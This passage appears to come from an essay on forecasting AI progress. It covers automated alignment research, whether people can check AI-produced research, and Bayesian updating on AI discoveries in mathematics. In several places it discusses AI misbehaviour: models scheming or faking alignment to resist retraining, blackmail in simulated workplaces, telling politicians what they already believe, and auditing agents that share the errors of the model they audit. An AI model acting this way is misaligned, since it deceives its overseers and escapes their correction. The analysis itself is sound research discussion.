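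For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. For a human baseline, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea in every case, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

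The repairs may also have harmed the model's other abilities more than the headline result indicates. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged those abilities, but their samples were so small that they counted only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

Most of the agents' ideas were close to published ones. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, as an earlier paper had done. On power seeking, 95% used a standard way of training on preferences. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference to their results.

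Chen and colleagues then accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as sufficiently novel. The novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while human ideas scored 36 and 41 respectively. The novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In an open-ended audit, where another AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

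In the nanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, Prime Intellect's agents made no progress under a novelty rule. One explanation is that contestants had already spent years improving the speedrun, while these small models still had plenty of easy improvements left. The agents used here were also newer. The judge rated how unfamiliar a method was, so a high score could reflect an unusual combination of existing concepts.

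A smaller test came closer to what companies would need, because the AI researcher was weaker than the model it had to align. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on an automated audit of all ten failures to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been working to improve that same score, so the 65% may overstate how well the method would do elsewhere.

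These experiments are good evidence that recombination is enough to reduce alignment failures people can already measure. They are much weaker evidence about the rest of the field, because the researchers chose problems that could be scored. Anthropic describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging". Unknown failures have no benchmark, and some known ones may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each test slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities even if agents do most of the research.

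### Whether judging is easier than producing

The case for automating alignment research has long depended on the claim that people can recognise good work they couldn't have produced. Jan Leike, then one of the leaders of OpenAI's alignment research, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. For example, it may be extremely hard to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but anyone can multiply them to check.

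*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) gives a more detailed version of the argument. Researchers already have measures for several parts of the field, such as PGR for weak supervision and automated audits for the behaviour of finished models. For other parts, they could write a marking scheme and keep improving it until it was hard to cheat. They also only need to build an AI researcher that is as good as they are and that they have reason to trust, and they will still be able to read its work. It can then help them with the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence.

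Leike's evidence on novelty is that his team spends only a very small fraction of its time on decisions based on taste. If models turn out to have poor taste, he suggests letting them try many things, filtering the findings and replicating the interesting ones. Recent progress supports his view to some extent. Anthropic's models used to resort to blackmail and similar behaviour in simulated workplaces, and Leike says fairly simple training data reduced this to essentially zero.

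But the time a decision takes is a poor measure of how much depends on it. A team might choose its direction in a week and follow it for two years. Leike also concedes that his team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress.

A commenter on his post objected that replication by AI would not provide the protection it does in human science. Different groups of people make different mistakes and criticise one another, whereas copies of one model tend to share their mistakes. A reviewer also cannot isolate the judgement calls and check only those, because an agent makes them constantly, for example when it decides which results to plot or which pattern is interesting enough to report.

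Bowkis and colleagues develop this into an argument about adding up evidence. Suppose a company starts with a 50% probability that its new model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, even though none of the ten papers contains a mistake.

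They expect AI research to make this worse. Agents can produce far more papers than people can read carefully, and if developers train them on human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice. Later, agents would also invent new research paradigms and new measures such as PGR, and a flaw in a measure would spread to all the work that uses it. Novelty affects checking most here, because people have less experience of how a more original measure fails.

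Part of this has a reasonable answer. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems produce logs and other intermediate records that can make their work easier to audit than a person's. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which they couldn't do with their staff. Bowkis and colleagues themselves propose tests, such as giving agents research problems that people have finished since the models' training ended. But better records don't remove shared errors if the auditors are copies of the model they audit.

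John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is more pessimistic about judging outsourced research. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert can't make the client see why this is impossible. Wentworth thinks outsourcing fails this way by default when the client couldn't do the work. The expert may deliver something that only looks right, or the two may wrongly believe that they understand each other. He expects the main bottleneck in outsourcing alignment research to be how little the clients know about it.

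Wentworth's argument is too strong as a general claim about outsourcing. Patients benefit from surgery they couldn't perform, and most office work relies on other people's skills. But patients can see how earlier operations turned out, and surgeons have reputations to lose. The argument works best for the parts of alignment research where no outcome is available until it is too late to use it.

He also argues that a company might accept an empty solution to alignment and then let its AI improve itself. Critics have asked why an AI that produces empty safety research would not produce equally empty ideas for improving itself. But quick tests can pick out the few good ideas about training from many bad ones, as in Karpathy's experiment. If an AI had the same mixture of ideas about alignment, there might be no way to pick out the good ones. The pessimistic argument therefore doesn't depend on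 AI being less original in alignment than in capabilities.

Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* suggests testing whether agents can go beyond the research that people show them by keeping all alignment research from 2020 to 2025 out of the training data and seeing how much of it they discover. This test would resemble the attempts to rediscover relativity, and leaks would be just as hard to prevent. Researchers could grade new concepts and routine findings separately, so the test would give some evidence about agents' ability to produce each.

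Clymer distinguishes whether the agents can find the answer from whether they would report it. An agent might know far more than anyone about the effects of a minimum wage, but tell each politician what that politician already believes, because its training rewarded reasoning that seemed sound to people. So an agent could pass the historical test and still be unreliable on questions where nobody knows the answer.

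### Whether the field lacks its basic concepts

Some researchers think better checking would not be enough, because the field doesn't yet have the right ideas to check. This view is common at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on alignment theory since long before language models. Its president, Nate Soares, argues that an AI system's abilities will at some point begin to generalise very widely but its alignment will not generalise as well, so methods that had worked until then would probably fail. He reviewed a range of research proposals in 2022 and concluded that the field was neglecting this problem.

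Soares is diagnosing what Wiggins calls conceptual uninspiration. If he is right, agents that search existing methods faster would produce more methods that fail at the same point. The 2026 experiments don't refute this, because they didn't test a system that people couldn't understand or one that had changed as much as he expects.

Experts can be wrong about such a diagnosis, as number theorists were about the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. But the analogy with alignment is limited, because mathematicians had an exact statement to prove and a way to check a proof mechanically. Alignment researchers disagree about what they would have to show, and agreeing on that may itself require a conceptual advance.

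Carlsmith examines the related view that people must understand minds and values very deeply before they can align a superintelligence. He accepts that someone, possibly an AI system, will need deep understanding, but he replies that understanding usually comes with testable predictions. Engineers needed a lot of theory to build rockets and nuclear reactors, and he doubts that much of it was impossible to check with experiments and mathematics. A theory of alignment that makes no predictions may be less useful for building anything.

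He still expects the full path to a safe superintelligence to require some conceptual research. He plans to automate experimental research first and use it to improve people's ability to judge conceptual research. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. Or they could hold back recent results in string theory and see whether physicists from other fields can use an AI system to reproduce them.

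Success in string theory might not carry over to alignment, where there may be no agreed result to reproduce. To show how little agreement there is, Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who says that he and Paul Christiano, another leading researcher, argued about alignment for years in front of an audience that could not work out which of them was right. Yudkowsky considers both of them honest, and thinks claims from an AI that might be lying would be even harder to judge.

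Evan Hubinger of Anthropic takes a position between Leike's and MIRI's. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) describes most current models as pretty well aligned but argues that the hard parts of alignment haven't come up yet. One is supervising systems whose work people can't understand, which removes the ground truth researchers now use to correct mistakes. The other is ensuring that a model behaves well for the right reasons. So far, models that behaved badly have been easy to catch, often because they wrote their intentions down.

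He is most concerned about training AI to pursue goals over long periods, for example by running a business. Such training rewards gathering resources and influence. A system that acquired its own long-term goals might pretend to be aligned so that further training would not change those goals. At the start of 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this source at 20 to 25%, and in late 2025 he thought developers had hardly begun the kind of training that would cause it.

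Hubinger supports automating alignment research, but he thinks people still have to work on the hard parts now. Someone has to align the automated researcher, and people who have never worked on a problem can't give the researcher useful feedback on it. Leike could answer that a human-level researcher would arrive before systems that nobody can understand, so people can leave the hard parts until it can help. That depends on companies pausing to use it. If they go from human-level research to much stronger systems in a few months, it will have little time to help.

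Most of the work Hubinger wants is experimental. He thinks interpretability could let researchers keep checking models after their behaviour stops being informative, and that model organisms could let them practise finding hidden flaws in models where the flaws are already known. If he is right, alignment research may be harder to check than capabilities research but not need many more transformational ideas. The case that alignment needs a larger share of such ideas rests mostly on arguments like Soares's, and nobody has measured that share.

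### Which kind of research would finish first

A forecaster can still work out what a difference between the two fields would imply. Suppose that AI makes ordinary research ten times as fast but doesn't speed up transformational steps (a = 10, b = 1). If those steps take up 10% of capabilities research and 40% of alignment research, capabilities research runs at 5.3 times the old pace, as in the earlier example, and alignment research at only 2.2 times. In the year to the end of 2027, when some forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, capabilities research would advance by 5.3 years of work at the old pace and alignment research by 2.2.

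The table shows how long each kind would take if both had ten years of work left at the old pace.

| Assumption | Capabilities research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| a = 10, b = 1 | 1.9 years | 4.6 years |
| Ordinary work becomes 100 times as fast | 1.1 years | 4.1 years |
| AI also triples the speed of alignment's transformational steps | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |
| Ordinary work can fully replace transformational work, a = 10 | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |

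Capabilities and alignment research would finish at the same time without AI, but with it, alignment research finishes 2.7 years after capabilities research, even though AI more than doubles the pace of alignment research. Better AI of the same kind would increase the ratio of capabilities speed to alignment speed, because it can speed up capabilities research by a factor of at most 10 and alignment research by at most 2.5. On the first row's assumptions, alignment research would finish first only if it had less than about 41% as much work left as capabilities research.

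The order is sensitive to b. If AI made alignment's transformational steps slightly more than three times as fast but didn't speed up those in capabilities research, alignment would finish first. AI could do this without having the ideas itself, by helping people test theories of alignment that they now only argue about, as Carlsmith hopes. Wen and colleagues also want to hand well-specified problems to agents so that people can spend more time on vaguer ones. The formula already includes the hours this would free for existing staff, but companies could also move people over from capabilities research.

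Capabilities research could also be slower than the formula implies. Testing its most important ideas may require very large training runs, while Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power. Capabilities research might also have to wait for a new paradigm. If a forecaster replaces the 10% share with a 40% chance that it needs one, and assumes that new paradigms arrive once every ten years on average without help from AI, there is a 25% chance that it will still be waiting after 4.6 years. But alignment research might not benefit from all of that wait, since a new kind of AI could make some of the work on language models irrelevant.

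Suppose instead that the slow 40% of alignment research consists of people checking results at the old pace, rather than finding new concepts. The formula still gives 4.6 years, but a company could skip the checking and appear to finish in 0.6 years, well before capabilities research did. The forecast date for a company saying it has solved alignment could therefore be much earlier than the forecast date for it actually doing so.

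Chan and colleagues recommend that companies measure the automation of safety research separately from that of capabilities research. When they wrote in March 2026, it was unclear whether AI helped safety teams as much as other teams. Staff surveys would be the easiest place to start and could improve on the guesses of 10% and 40%. The surveys would need to cover how much of the finished work someone had checked, since an alignment team that skipped its checks would report a larger speed-up than one that did them.

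## Updating the forecast when new discoveries arrive

The shares of 10% and 40% were guesses, and forecasters will have to revise them as AI systems discover more. People have argued publicly about AI discoveries since early 2025, so we can check who said in advance what would change their mind, and whether it did.

### The claim that models had discovered nothing

In early 2025 Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal agents, wrote that language models had "never done anything important". He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". He called this a crux, meaning his wider view of the models depended on it.

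Abram Demski quoted the claim on the forum LessWrong and asked for counterexamples, offering a rumour as the first. In the rumour, a chemist stuck on one step of a synthesis asked a language model for help. Its answer explained what was going wrong and included a change that worked. The chemist then searched for the idea elsewhere and couldn't find it.

Readers offered several more cases. An immunologist was very impressed by a model's idea for treating exhausted immune cells, but others wanted to see it tested. Google's "AI co-scientist" had produced five hypotheses, one of which matched a laboratory's confirmed but unpublished result. Another reader then found that the laboratory had published a related result and given it to the system. A reader also mentioned FunSearch's cap set. The best example may have been a mathematics paper for which a model suggested a conjecture and found a neater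 proof than the human authors had, though they had picked that proof from many bad ones.

Wyeth replied that the paper had changed his view slightly. He thought FunSearch was a poor example because its engineers couldn't keep running it to get more theorems. When a reader asked what would count, he said a proof of any open conjecture would, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for that purpose. He also said the standard was "conceptual knowledge production". These two tests must have seemed much the same in early 2025, because models had met neither. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 2026 showed that they differ, since it settled a famous open question without introducing a new concept.

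One of Demski's readers also warned against crediting the human with every joint insight until a model can do the whole job alone. The model's progress would then look like a sudden jump, even though people could have predicted it.

When Dwarkesh Patel asked in April 2025 why models that knew so much had discovered nothing, the writer Gwern suggested that they lacked idle background thought. A person's mind keeps wandering between tasks and sometimes connects two ideas, but a model does nothing until somebody asks it a question. Gwern proposed a "day-dreaming loop" to keep a model thinking in the background, at considerable expense. Most of the discoveries of 2026 came instead from models that worked for a long time on problems people had given them. Those discoveries evidently didn't require day-dreaming, though it might still help a model find questions that nobody has posed.

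RAND's June 2025 commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* predicted that experts would keep disagreeing about whether AI's ideas were groundbreaking or obvious, because "novel" and "useful" are fuzzy words. That describes the arguments of 2026 well. Its author had found no case of a language model making a conceptual discovery like Kekulé's ring, meaning an idea that people could understand once somebody explained it and could then build on. But the author also doubted that an indisputable demonstration of good and useful new ideas would come soon, and the unit distance result arrived eleven months later.

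In a debate about AlphaEvolve, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen said he learned little about general intelligence from its results, because he expected gains wherever a machine could grind through algebra. He would consider a machine originating mathematical concepts a fairly strong sign of general intelligence.

### How they responded to the results of 2026

Wyeth began to change his mind before the famous proofs. By late 2025 he thought he had underestimated reasoning models, although he still hadn't seen a very convincing original insight from them and worried that he might be updating too far. In early 2026 he lost a bet with Daniel Kokotajlo about the length of tasks AI could complete, and wrote that he now considered very short timelines more likely than not.

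After OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, Wyeth pointed out that companies were spending far more on mathematics than anyone had before, so many more theorems might appear even if the models were not superhuman mathematicians. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, put the computing cost of that result at $15 million or more. Wyeth's point is a good one, but it would be more convincing if he had published it before the result, and he regretted that he hadn't.

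Benson-Tilsen said, when asked, that AI's solutions to some Erdős problems had changed his mind very little. This fits what he had said earlier, since those solutions introduced no new concepts. But he added that even a new concept that interested mathematicians might be a poor test, because some such concepts might be easy to find. He may be right, but that leaves no result that would clearly count against his view.

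Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, learned in late February that Claude had solved a problem he had worked on for several weeks. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". Aaronson went much further in September. He recalled that sceptics of twenty years ago, himself included, used to say that the time to panic would be when AI solved a Millennium problem. He admitted he had been wrong about how important AI would become, and gave his current position as a very long row of capital A's. Neither gave a probability, so it is hard to tell how far their views moved.

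Patel gave dates in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He thought results in mathematics had answered his old question, because models were now connecting ideas from different areas to solve important problems.

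Patel did not conclude that the models could transform a field. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees hardly any sign so far that AI can pose important questions or open up deep new areas of mathematics. Patel replied that the models had solved a Millennium problem anyway. Mathematicians often care about a conjecture because it might lead to new concepts, whereas AI companies mainly want a training method that works. He therefore expects recombination to be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

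His example is the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told him that people could have invented it two years earlier, because many already knew that attention made training easier to run in parallel. This is plausible, but it relies on an essay that Douglas has not finished, and most inventions look easier afterwards. The argument also wouldn't cover research aimed at understanding, which includes some alignment research.

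Patel gave up the forecasting argument's second premise but not its first. He also kept his earlier view that models lack some basic ability to learn, and defended it again eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. A forecaster who treated whether AI can discover things as a single question would miss that only one of these views had changed.

### How far one proof should move a forecast

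Bayes' rule gives the size of an update. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that models only recombine and that they can also transform. The forecaster thinks a famous proof by a certain date has a probability of 0.2 if models only recombine and 0.6 if they can transform. If the proof arrives, then

P(only recombine) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

Now suppose recombination could also have produced the proof quite easily, so the 0.2 should have been 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.25/0.55, or 45%, so the proof that seemed decisive has hardly changed the odds.

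The choice between 0.2 and 0.5 also determines how to treat a year without a proof:

| Chance of a proof if models only recombine | "Only recombine" after a proof | "Only recombine" after no proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 56% |

Either row is defensible, but a forecaster has to use the same row for both outcomes. Forecasters who took the lack of discoveries in early 2025 as strong evidence that models only recombine were using the top row, so the proofs of 2026 should have lowered their estimate to 25%. Anyone who now says that recombination was always likely to prove famous theorems is using the bottom row, and should admit that the earlier lack of discoveries showed little. Taking 67% from one row and 45% from the other is cheating, but forecasters who never wrote the numbers down can easily do it without noticing.

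Forecasters therefore have to state in advance which results a hypothesis rules out, or at least makes unlikely. The hypothesis "models only recombine" rules out almost nothing if people can call any new result a recombination afterwards. The best-known proofs of 2026 mostly combined known techniques, so the bottom row now looks closer to the truth.

Further proofs should count for less than the first because the proofs came from similar models with similar training. Once one proof has shown how far recombination can go, the next is less surprising on either view. Treating five proofs as independent would overstate the evidence, lowering the probability of "only recombine" from 50% to 0.4% using the top row, or to 29% using the bottom row. A result of a different kind, such as a definition that other mathematicians adopt, would be new evidence.

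The second premise needs its own update. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that models only recombine existing ideas and, if so, a 60% chance that this will delay capabilities research. The chance of a novelty bottleneck is then 30%. After a year of new proofs, the forecaster lowers the first figure only to 45%, but lowers the second to 40% because recombination solved problems that were thought to require new concepts. The chance of a bottleneck falls to 18%. Most of that drop comes from the second figure, which is how Patel could change his forecast so much without crediting the models with new concepts.

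### Writing the question before the answer

Before the result is known, a forecaster should write down the prediction, who will judge it, its deadline, and how much each possible result would change the forecast. The last item shows whether the question is worth asking.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Erdil's odds are 1 to 4, so a result four times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's would bring Erdil to 50%. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, which could presumably do both, so if Erdil's prediction comes true, it will do little to show which view is right.

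These three questions would separate the views about novelty better:

1. **By 31 December 2027, will three unconnected research groups publish theorems that use a concept an AI system introduced?** None of the groups may have ties to the system's developer. Two specialists, chosen now, decide whether the older vocabulary already had a short phrase for the concept, and a third breaks ties. The system's full logs must show that the concept did not come from a person. If the developer withholds the logs of an otherwise qualifying case, the question is void.
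2. **By 30 June 2027, will agents improve on the starting method in the nanoGPT optimiser contest by at least 1% under a rule against recombining public methods?** A human team gets the same rule and the same computing budget. Reviewers apply the rule without knowing which side proposed an idea, and an improvement must survive ten repeat runs. If neither side succeeds, the question is void, because the rule may simply have been too strict.
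3. **By 31 December 2027, will an outside evaluator confirm that an AI system proposed a change that halved the computing power needed to train a leading model?** The evaluator must have access to the company's records and find that no person suggested the main idea. The change can show any kind of novelty. If no company gives an evaluator this access, the question is void.

The third question is about the bottleneck itself, so it tests a different hypothesis, namely that capabilities research needs a new paradigm that AI will not help to find. This hypothesis starts at a probability of 40%, as it did earlier. All the probabilities below are illustrative.

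| Question | Starting belief in the pessimistic hypothesis | Chance of "yes" if it is true | Chance of "yes" if it is false | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adopted concept | 50% | 5% | 30% | 14% | 58% |
| 2. Contest with a novelty rule | 50% | 20% | 60% | 25% | 67% |
| 3. Halved training cost | 40% | 10% | 40% | 14% | 50% |

A "yes" to the first question would be strong evidence against the pessimists' view, but a "no" would be only weak evidence for it, because other researchers may need more than a year to adopt a good concept. Either answer to the second question would be informative, and it would be fairly cheap to test.

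The third directly affects a timeline. In the earlier example, a forecaster with a 40% belief in the bottleneck gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 67% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. With everything else unchanged, a "yes" would raise that chance to about 85% and a "no" would lower it to about 60%.

### Common errors

Aaronson describes a "neverending shell game" in which people dismiss whatever AI has just done and promise to reconsider after the next feat. His remedy is to imagine how one would have reacted to the news twenty years earlier. This can remind people of a standard they have forgotten, but it can't show that the standard was a good one. Many people once thought that championship chess would require general intelligence, but IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It was reasonable to drop chess as a test after that, but people who drop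 a test should also become less confident in their ability to choose the next one.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers handled this better in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). He dated his assessment to early August, said he expected it to go out of date quickly, and looked for descriptions of the models' abilities that existing results already contradicted. One such description was that the models are good only at finding counterexamples, but they had also proved difficult statements.

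To learn from announced discoveries, a forecaster needs to know how many attempts were made and preferably what they cost. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of giving a stuck chemist a new idea that works. If a thousand chemists ask it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have a story like the one Demski heard. The story would be true, but it would be almost no evidence of how often models produce such ideas.

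The timing of announcements can mislead too. If a company saved up its results and released them on one day, METR's counts of public discoveries would jump without any change in what the company's models could do.

Speed can be mistaken for originality. Gowers reasoned in August that models could not yet be better than people at every part of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would already have produced many more results. Two months later OpenAI released hundreds. But this doesn't prove that models had become better at every part, since a fast system that knew only existing techniques would also produce many results wherever those techniques were enough.

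In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the pseudonymous writer dynomight (2026) recorded an impression of the field in October as a "time capsule", expecting people to claim later that it had all been obvious. AI could often do in minutes what would have taken dynomight hours, but it made dynomight only about 50% more productive overall because it was still bad at some of the other steps. If AI made the steps it was good at instantaneous, those steps had previously taken about a third of dynomight's time. Someone who measured only those steps would have seen an enormous speedup but would not have learned who was coming up with the ideas.
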